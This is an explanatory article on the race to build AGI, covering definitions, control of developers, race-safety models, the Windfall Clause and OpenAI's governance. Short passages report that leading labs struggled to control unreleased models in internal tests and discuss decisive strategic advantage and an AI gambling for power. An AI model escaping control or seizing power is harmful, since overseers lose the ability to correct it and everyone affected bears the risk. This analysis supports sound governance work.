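# Competition among AGI developers and who would control the first AGI

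## What controlling an AGI means, and who was trying to build one in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, whereas older AI systems each handled a narrow task such as playing chess or filtering spam. A small number of companies and state-backed laboratories, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. An AGI could take over a large share of paid work, and perhaps much of scientific research and military planning, so the organisation that builds one first may gain unusual wealth and power. Who would hold that power depends on which organisation gets there first and on its owners, board, legal duties and government.

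### What counts as AGI

In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints the passage, which almost nobody noticed at the time. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, didn't know of Gubrud when he coined the term again in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

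The most important definition of AGI for questions of control is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because it defines AGI by the work a system can do, it bears directly on money and power, and a system can meet it without thinking as humans do. The definition is also loose, because the charter does not list the work that counts, specify whether manual labour is included, or give a procedure for deciding when AGI has been achieved.

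Other definitions use different thresholds. Expert surveys have often asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats as close to OpenAI's definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests to each. On that scale GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, its 2025 successor, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. By this measure at least, none of the developers competing to build AGI in 2023 was close to having it.

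This looseness mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main investor. From 2019 OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, whose commercial rights were to lapse once AGI existed. Whoever could declare AGI could therefore end those rights. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording year by year. A 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information reported in December 2024, tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's charter used a different test, based on the work a system could do. In October 2025 the two companies gave an independent expert panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concludes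 that the clause is no longer in force.

There is still no agreed definition of AGI. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the word no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, idea. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports the exchange and sets out four incompatible definitions in use at or around the leading laboratories. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* argues that AGI arrived several years ago on some older definitions, because generality is separate from level of ability, and the first chatbots were already general despite being rather bad at most tasks. Two months after GPT-6 Astra's release, an Anthropic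 mathematician announced that the company's model Claude had been used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Elon Musk took the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that machines still could not learn to drive as a teenager does, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. People may thus argue for years over what counts as "the first AGI", perhaps after the developer in question already has most of the power that the label was supposed to mark.

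### What counts as control

Under American securities rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), control is "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company or person, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. A supplier or lender with the right contract can therefore control a company without owning any of it.

For AGI, the idea of control needs to be slightly broader. Control over a developer is the power to decide what it builds, how people may use the result and who receives the gains. Someone can hold one of these powers without the others. For example, a board might have full say over when to release a model but no say over profits it has already promised to investors.

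Control over a developer is also different from control over the AI system, which is an engineering problem. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more advanced than those they had released, and that both were struggling to control these models even in internal tests. Axios cited people with knowledge of the companies' internal discussions, and the Turkish state broadcaster relayed the story in TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*. If the report is right, even a perfectly designed board with undisputed authority over a company could be unable to control its models. The question of who legally controls a developer is worth asking only if engineers can at least roughly control the system.

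Four questions bring out how one developer differs from another.

1. Who appoints and removes its leaders? Share of ownership is a poor guide, because a company can separate voting rights from rights to profit. A founder with special shares may have most of the votes and a small part of the stock.
2. Who has a claim on the gains? Usually this means shareholders, without limit. It can also mean investors up to a fixed sum, a charity, a government, or (so far only on paper) the public at large.
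3. What legal duty binds it? Directors of an ordinary company answer to the company and its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must weigh that purpose as well. A mission statement that nobody can enforce in court is not a duty in this sense, however sincere its authors.
4. Who can overrule it? A state can forbid a release or commandeer a technology. An investor can refuse the next round of money, and a supplier of computing power can refuse the chips and data centres without which training stops. None of them needs a seat on the board.

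The answers can conflict for the same developer, and the fourth may cancel out the other three. A board that has a strong public duty and can choose its own chief executive is still in a weak position if one company supplies all the developer's computers.

### Counting the projects in 2020

The fullest count of AGI projects from before the chatbot boom comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. For *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched the web, scholarly databases, the company directory Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and the journal and conference proceedings of the small academic field known as AGI research. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, then sorted projects by type of institution, country,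 military links, stated goals, attention to safety, openness of code and size. They used only published material and searched mainly in English, so they regard their total as a lower bound.

There were 72 projects in total. Of these, 39 were housed at least partly in private corporations, 15 in universities, 6 in listed companies, 6 in nonprofits and 3 in government bodies, while 7 had no institution behind them (four projects are counted twice). Thirty-two were based in the United States, 5 in China and 4 in the United Kingdom, and no other country had more than 3. Six operated in both the United States and China, which led the researchers to describe the relationship between the two countries as more cooperative than competitive.

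Nine projects had identifiable military connections, defined very broadly to include any military funding, even for basic science. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that two projects had no such connections and could not tell for the other 61. They found no public sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but noted that their data would not have revealed a secret programme. The only two projects housed entirely within a government both belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and both had worked with a Chinese military medical academy.

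Of the 72 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues covered, 45 were in for-profit corporations, but only 3 gave profit as a goal, and 26 of the 45 corporate projects said they were working for humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only explicit statements, and they warn that many of these companies may want profit without saying so. Stated goals therefore hardly distinguish one company from another, and anyone who wants to know whom an AGI would serve has to look at votes, contracts and legal duties.

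The survey is a poor guide to who would lead three years later because it left out groups working on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded these groups because there were too many to count and because specialists disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Deep learning then produced the large language models, systems trained to predict text, that nearly all the leading developers of 2023 relied on. Of the fourteen developers in the table below, only six had a project among the 72 in the survey: OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. Four of the others did not yet exist.

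### The field at the end of 2023

"Best model" in the table means the strongest general language model the developer had announced by 31 December 2023. Open weights are trained parameters that the developer has published, so others can run and alter the model.

| Developer | Owner or backer | Declared aim | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit parent over a company with capped profits; Microsoft the main investor | AGI that benefits all of humanity | GPT-4 Turbo |
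| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, the listed parent of Google | AGI, built responsibly for humanity's benefit | Gemini Ultra (announced, not yet on general release) |
| Anthropic | Private public benefit corporation; Google and Amazon among its investors | Advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Claude 2.1 |
| Meta | Listed company; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Open research and AI for its own products; AGI from January 2024 | Llama 2 (open weights) |
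| xAI | Private company under Elon Musk | To understand the universe | Grok-1 |
| Microsoft | Listed company with dispersed shareholders | AI throughout its software and cloud services | Phi-2, a small model; GPT-4 Turbo under licence |
| Baidu | Listed company; founder Robin Li has most of the votes | AI for search, cloud services and driverless cars | Ernie 4.0 |
| Alibaba | Listed company | AI for cloud services and commerce | Tongyi Qianwen 2.0; Qwen-72B (open weights) |
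| Tencent | Listed company | AI for messaging, games and cloud services | Hunyuan |
| Zhipu | Private offshoot of Tsinghua University; venture, corporate and state-backed investors | AGI | ChatGLM3 (smaller version with open weights) |
| Moonshot | Private company; founders and venture investors | AGI | The model behind its chatbot Kimi |
| DeepSeek | Private company; money from the hedge fund High-Flyer | AGI | DeepSeek LLM 67B (open weights) |
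| Beijing Academy of AI | Nonprofit institute with city and ministry backing | Basic research towards general AI | Aquila2 (open weights) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public institute with city backing | Basic research and general-purpose models | InternLM (open weights) |

An observer in 2023 could easily have divided this list into Western companies that existed to make money for their shareholders and Chinese developers that would obey the Chinese state when it mattered. On that view, whoever won, the gains from AGI would go first either to a company's owners or to a one-party government, and nobody else would have a claim to them.

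Much of this sorting is accurate. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary companies, and nothing in their structure ranks a public purpose above returns to shareholders. Of the eight Chinese entries, two began as public institutes, but the other six were companies, several with founders, venture investors and stock-market listings much like their American counterparts. Those six belong in the second group only if the state can direct companies it does not own, which depends on what powers it has over private business and how often it uses them.

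OpenAI and Anthropic fit neither category. No government owned them or chose their leaders. Both sold products and took investors' money, but each had founding documents meant to put something above profit, so they can reasonably be called charter-bound. OpenAI's charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and includes a promise to stop competing with a safer project in some circumstances. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, in a copy of its website from the following spring, describes a company governed by a nonprofit, with a cap on profits so that it could redistribute the excess.

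The two-way split was wrong about who had formal authority over two of the fourteen developers at the end of 2023. The error matters because those two had built some of the strongest models in the table and were plausible candidates to build the first AGI. A sceptic in 2023 would have replied that charters are easy to write, and that a company which must raise billions from investors will end up serving them whatever its founding documents say. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how the documents hold up under pressure, not a description of who had formal authority at the time.

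### What being first is worth

This matters most if the first developer to reach AGI keeps its advantage. The standard argument that it might comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of the term as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that no rival or coalition of rivals could stop it.

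The argument depends on whether the leader's head start is longer than the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it is, the leader gets there before anyone else reaches human level. A lead of months could be enough, according to a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*. The reason to expect such fast progress is that AI research is itself mental work, so a developer with an AGI could run many copies of it as researchers to help build a better one.

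Suppose two developers are six months apart and the abilities of each double every three months. The leader is two doublings ahead, and stays four times ahead for as long as both continue at that rate. Now suppose that a developer that reaches AGI starts to double its abilities every month, because the system is doing the research. When the second developer reaches AGI six months after the first, the first has doubled six more times and is 64 times ahead. How much a six-month lead matters therefore depends on whether progress speeds up at AGI, by how much, and whether greater abilities in the laboratory turn into power outside it.

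Others have applied the argument to states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" as one source of American leverage. Both focus on the power of states rather than on a company ruling the world. That seems right, because a company with such a system would still have its offices, staff and data centres in some country, whose government could overrule it. If being first confers lasting power, much of it may pass to a state that had no role in building the system.

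Whoever gains the advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not conquer the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes such restraint to a fear of loss: people will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory for a little more. An AI acting for itself might lack this fear and be more likely to gamble. But if people remain in charge of the AI, they will still be cautious, and the objection to Bostrom largely holds.

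The first reason to doubt that the first developer's power would last is that its head start may be short. In 2023 several developers were using broadly similar methods, and researchers moved between them, taking their knowledge with them. That makes leads of months more likely than leads of years, and a lead of months would be decisive only if events moved fast. Several developers could also reach AGI more or less together. The Axios report gives this some support, since it describes two rivals holding far stronger unreleased models at the same time. But keeping the best model private could also lengthen a developer's lead by giving competitors less to copy, and it prevents outsiders from telling how far ahead the developer is.

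Open weights also weaken the first developer's position. Once another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, everyone who can run that model has an AGI too, so the leader's monopoly lasts only as long as its lead over the best developer that publishes weights. By the end of 2023, Meta and five of the eight Chinese developers in the table were publishing weights. Publishing weights does not spread computing power, however, and a developer with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Open weights therefore do more to stop one organisation from being the only one with an AGI than to make everyone equal.

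Racing to build superintelligence may be a mistake even if being first would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the United States races because it expects such an advantage, and is right to expect it, the race itself increases the danger of war between great powers, of losing control of the system, and of undermining liberal democracy at home. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority and that the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

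It is unclear how long a first developer's power would last, mainly because nobody knows how fast AI would improve once it was doing most of the research. If the lead lasted, the rules about votes, gains and duties in one developer's charter could end up governing everyone, and it would be enough for that developer to have good rules. If the lead lasted only a few months, a winner bound by a charter could decide how to use its own AGI and share its own profits, but it would have no say over the next three or four developers to build one.

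## The Windfall Clause and the model of a race it answers

A developer that expects to lose everything by coming second has a reason to hurry, and hurrying usually means taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of this problem. In 2020, researchers at the same institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. Their main concern was fairness, but the race model gives a second reason for such a promise. If the winner has to share, losing is less frightening, and the runner-up has less reason to take less care.

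### A race in which care costs speed

In the model, several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which covers its skill, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest developer wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended is the winner's safety level, *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

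A developer values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, it does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two developers who know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e* from that success, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent between the two when

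*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety is Δ/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, because the follower would gain by overtaking if the leader took any more care. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader's safety is 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 0.8. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.4 and lowers the probability of disaster to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, and the probability of disaster is 0.

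The enmity in this formula is the follower's. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all developers have the same enmity, which makes this easy to miss, but the leader's enmity does not appear in the derivation. Even a leader that does not mind losing would rather win, because it can always win with more safety than the follower could. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% if the follower's enmity is 1, even when the leader has none, and zero if the follower's enmity is 0.2, even when the leader is bitter. A charter-bound leader's good intentions therefore make the race safer only if the runner-up believes in them and minds losing less as a result.

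The model's numbers are hard to connect to real developers. Δ is measured in units of safety, so a developer with a lead of 0.2 could add 0.2 more safety and still draw level. Nobody knows how to convert months or benchmark scores into that unit. The model also has a single winner and a single decision, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from small accidents. It is best read as showing the direction of each factor's effect.

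### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race. As μ falls, a developer can gain more by skimping on precautions, and as it approaches 0 the developers take none.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5.

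| What each developer knows | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More developers make the race more dangerous in every row. When everyone's capability is public, this is because adding developers makes the top two more likely to be close in capability. The general rule has one exception, which can occur when each developer knows only its own capability. Only weak developers then take risks, and a weak one is unlikely to win against many others. When μ is 6, going from two developers to five therefore lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

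Information also raises the danger, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. The race is safest when no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. In their abstract, they state as a general rule that more knowledge means more danger, but their results include exceptions. When μ and enmity are both low, developers who know everyone's capability can be safer than those who know only their own. With two developers and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

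It is unclear how to act on this finding. Secrecy may reduce the pressure to race, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can hinder trust, which lowers enmity. Their more robust suggestions are for developers to merge, share technology, or agree on common aims.

### A promise made before anyone is rich

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract that a company would sign before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits. The company would commit to giving away a rising share of its profits once they passed certain fractions of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The thresholds are fractions because a sum that looks like a windfall today could be fairly ordinary in a much larger economy.

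The proposal's brackets are illustrative and work like income tax brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues apply them to a company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Share given away | Profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
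| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion for the year, or just under 10% of its profits. No company has come close to making profits that large. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1%, and O'Keefe and colleagues could find no company in history that had passed 1%.

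The promise is cheap because any one company is so unlikely to earn windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise costs $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the biggest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. In return, the company might gain public goodwill, recruit researchers more easily and face less risk that governments seize its assets.

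O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument depends on the same low cost. American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts give them wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by its value at the time it was made. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to share options. In 2005, Facebook, which had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was reasonable because nobody could count on that outcome.

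The argument gets weaker as AGI gets closer. If the same annual bill had a 10% chance of coming due and payments were twenty years away, the expected cost would be about $59 billion, roughly ninety times as much. Directors would find an expense of that size much harder to defend as ordinary philanthropy. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project urgent for this reason.

One objection to the clause is that governments should tax the winner instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax would often be more legitimate, and they do not intend the clause to prevent one. But the clause can pay people in any country, while a national tax would mostly help citizens of the country that hosts the winner. The clause also requires agreement from a few companies instead of a political majority.

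The clause is much less ambitious about control. It gives people outside the company a claim on the gains and puts the company under a legal duty to pay, but it doesn't change who appoints the company's leaders. Even if the company paid in shares, O'Keefe and colleagues would make them non-voting, partly to avoid the legal problems that come with selling large stakes. They say that their proposal is about who benefits from advanced AI and that they leave the question of who should control it to others.

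### How a pledge changes the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) combines the Windfall Clause with the race model. In its version, the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. The paper also adds a second kind of enmity, *d*, towards the donation itself. At *d* = 0, a developer values money given to the clause's causes as highly as money it keeps, and at *d* = 1, it regards the donation as no better than a disaster.

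The winner and the loser get the same value from the donated part, so they are competing only for the rest. This lowers the enmity that matters for the race from *e* to

*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

The leader's safety is then the lead divided by this smaller number.

In the earlier case, the lead was 0.2, the enmity was 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 60%. If *d* is 0.4 and both developers pledge 71% of the prize, the effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71, even though it gives most of the prize away, and the follower's rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

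The brackets in the original proposal fall far short of this. A company that owes 10% of its profits has an effective enmity of 0.47 instead of 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster only from 60% to about 57%. Even a company whose profits equalled the world's entire output would give away 47% under those brackets. A clause could therefore raise hundreds of billions of dollars a year for good causes and still do very little to slow a race.

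Bova and colleagues then ask when developers would want to sign. They assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so each developer compares a race in which all have signed with one in which none has. They first consider an early clause, which developers sign before they know who is ahead. If everyone pledges the whole prize, nobody has a reason to cut corners, and each developer can count on a payoff of 1 − *d*. Signing makes sense if that is more than the developer would expect from a race without the clause.

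With two developers, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the race without a clause is worth about 0.58 to each, so they should sign if *d* is 0.42 or less. With five developers, the race is worth only 0.33 to each, so they should sign if *d* is 0.67 or less. If *d* is between 0.5 and 0.67, they would gain by signing even though they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the clause's causes.

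The gain is largest in dangerous races. If disaster is likely, developers have little chance of collecting the prize, so they give up little by exchanging it for safety. The gain also grows when enmity rises or when cutting corners becomes a more effective way to win. Bova and colleagues warn against making a race more dangerous to encourage signatures, since negotiations could fail and leave everyone worse off.

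Developers can also sign a late clause, after they know one another's capabilities, and this is often easier to agree on. They need only pledge the smallest share that makes the leader completely safe, such as the 71% in the example, whereas an early clause has to cover every possible lead and so requires pledging the whole prize. Unless the race is already fully safe, some late clause makes every developer better off whenever *d* is 0.5 or less. A leader that can already be completely safe without a clause gains nothing from signing. In races with very high enmity, the early clause can be easier to agree on, but Bova and colleagues find that developers in such races have strong reasons to sign either.

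This seems to contradict O'Keefe and colleagues, who expect companies to lose interest as their prospects improve. They compare the cost of the promise, which rises as the windfall comes nearer, with gains in reputation and politics. Bova and colleagues include the value of avoiding a disaster, which should matter more to a leading company once it sees a rival close behind. Which group is right depends largely on whether chief executives take the risk of disaster seriously, because one who thinks it negligible will see the clause as a very large donation.

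Donation enmity also depends on who spends the money. Letting companies influence the spending would presumably reduce the enmity and make them more willing to sign. But O'Keefe and colleagues want the distribution to be legitimate and accountable, with some voice for everyone it is meant to help, and each concession to the companies would make this harder to achieve.

### Sharing with the runner-up

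A later model reaches a similar conclusion by looking at when developers deploy an AGI. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players can each deploy a system worth *V*. It is safe with probability *π*. If it is not safe, both players suffer a loss *D*. The one who deploys first pays a cost *I* and, if all goes well, leaves a share *S* of the value to the other. The payoffs are

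first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however bad the disaster would be. The result is a range of values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", in which a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

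Suppose that *π* is 0.5, *I* is 1 and *D* is 10. If the second player gets nothing, each player wants to deploy first once *V* exceeds 2, but deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds 12. If the second player gets 40%, these thresholds rise to 10 and 20. At an equal split, no prize is large enough to make going first better than going second, because both players receive the same share and only the first pays the cost. The suicide region closes slightly before that, when the second player gets about 45%. If the disaster were larger, the split would have to be closer to equal to close the region.

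Tan treats windfall clauses as one way of sharing the prize, but their effect depends on who receives the money. Each dollar that goes from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two dollars. A dollar donated to the rest of the world narrows it by only one, since both players value the donation equally. Removing the motive to win therefore takes half the prize if the money goes to the rival, but the whole prize if it is donated. Paying the rival is much less attractive as public policy, however. It would make the second-richest AI company richer, and an agreement between competitors to split profits would be harder to defend to antitrust authorities than joint charity.

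The result depends on both players being equally safe. If a player believes it is more careful than its rival, deploying first also seems to reduce the chance of disaster. This extra motive gets stronger as the disaster gets worse, and it remains even if the players split the money equally. Tan attributes this reasoning to Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. This is awkward for developers bound by charters, because sincere concern about safety can become a reason to race.

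Tan also assumes that the race is already under way and that waiting means letting the rival go first. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, a large enough shared danger can make mutual restraint stable. The disagreement is about whether each side thinks the other would stop.

### Whether anyone could be held to it

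A windfall clause is hardest to uphold after the race. Bova and colleagues show that developers rarely want to leave the clause while they are still competing, because it protects them from a dangerous race. Once a developer has won safely, it has already had that protection and owes the money. Bova and colleagues recognise that their finding that the pledge is credible does not cover this stage, and they call doubts about whether firms will honour their commitments the largest concern.

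Some forms of evasion are fairly easy to prevent. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group. The company might sell the AI to one that had not signed, but the money from the sale would count as profit too. It might pay everything out to shareholders first, but corporate law forbids this if the company can't also cover its debts.

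These answers all assume a court that can make the company obey. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the recipients a stake in the company, making the company pay their lawyers, and letting them use its AI in court. The last suggestion has a weakness, since the company would be supplying the tool used against it. If an AGI gave the company anything like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, no contract would be enough to make it pay.

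Investors may prefer a rival that refuses to sign, because it can offer them a higher return. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company bound by the clause could sell new shares with a claim on the windfall that ranks ahead of the donation. That would help it raise money, but the public would be paid only after the new investors. The all-or-nothing version that Bova and colleagues use avoids putting signatories at a disadvantage, but it gives every competitor a veto.

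One-sided pledges may still be useful. The table applies the payoffs from their model to the earlier example (a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4) and varies who has pledged 71% of the prize.

| Who has signed | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 60% |
| Leader only | 0.47 | 53% |
| Follower only | 0.67 | 33% |
| Both | 1.00 | 0% |

The follower's signature has more effect than the leader's because it makes overtaking less rewarding, and the threat of being overtaken forces the leader to cut corners. The follower also gives up nothing by signing, since it expects to lose. A leader that signs alone ends up slightly worse off than if nobody had signed. These results assume that the follower's pledge is enforceable and that everyone knows who is ahead, though real developers may well disagree about who that is.

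The clause is of little use when a state owns the developer. A government that used an AGI for its armed forces or its own administration might never report a profit, in which case it would owe nothing under any of the brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the clause would need to measure something other than profit for such developers, but they don't suggest what. Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than companies to future research. A state could promise access to its AGI or a say in how it is used, but nobody could calculate what it owed from published accounts, and its own courts would be unlikely to enforce the promise. Private Chinese companies do have profits to pledge, and Chinese company law requires them to "bear social responsibilities". O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a promising start, though the provision is not enforceable and they stress that they are not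 experts in Chinese law.

O'Keefe and colleagues named no signatory in 2020, and the closest precedent they found at an AI developer was OpenAI's cap on what its investors could earn. Bova and colleagues still described the clause as a proposal a year later. Some preparatory work followed. *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, a series of short investigations into whether the clause would work in common-law countries outside the United States, stopped in 2023 when its author put other research first. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body that would hold the money on behalf of all humanity and begin by paying a basic income to the poorest, but its organisers were still working out the legal questions and how to govern it. A developer could in principle have signed a pledge privately, but that would not slow the race, because a pledge can reassure rivals only if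 they know about it.

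## OpenAI: nonprofit control and a cap on profit

OpenAI's founders did not want a company like Google to control AGI, so they designed a structure that included a cap on investors' returns. This cap is the closest precedent for the Windfall Clause.

### An alternative to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that became public years later through a lawsuit between them. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay if it worked. Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, quotes the email in an open letter against OpenAI's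 later restructuring.

Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company, in 2014. OpenAI's founders did not want AGI to be built by a business that answered to shareholders, so they set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the American tax authorities that it had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations, and that it would make its research freely available, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*.

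The founders soon began to worry about each other as well. In 2017 they discussed adding a for-profit company to raise more money, and Musk wanted to run it. In another email from the litigation, Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman, told Musk that the structure they were discussing would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. Musk left the board in 2018.

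### The structure of 2019

OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, but by 2019 it expected to need billions for computing power and staff. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

1. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so investors had no vote on who sat on its board.
2. Investors and employees received stakes with a maximum return. OpenAI set the maximum for its first investors at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.
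3. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.
4. The subsidiary's operating agreement ranked the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an investigation by a newsletter about the AI industry, quotes the clause. Everyone who took a stake signed an agreement accepting this order of priority, even if it cost them all their money.
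5. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.
6. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI.

Under the last term, once the nonprofit had declared AGI, it could have kept the system off the market, offered people subsidised access or handed control to a government body, as *Not for Private Gain* points out. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

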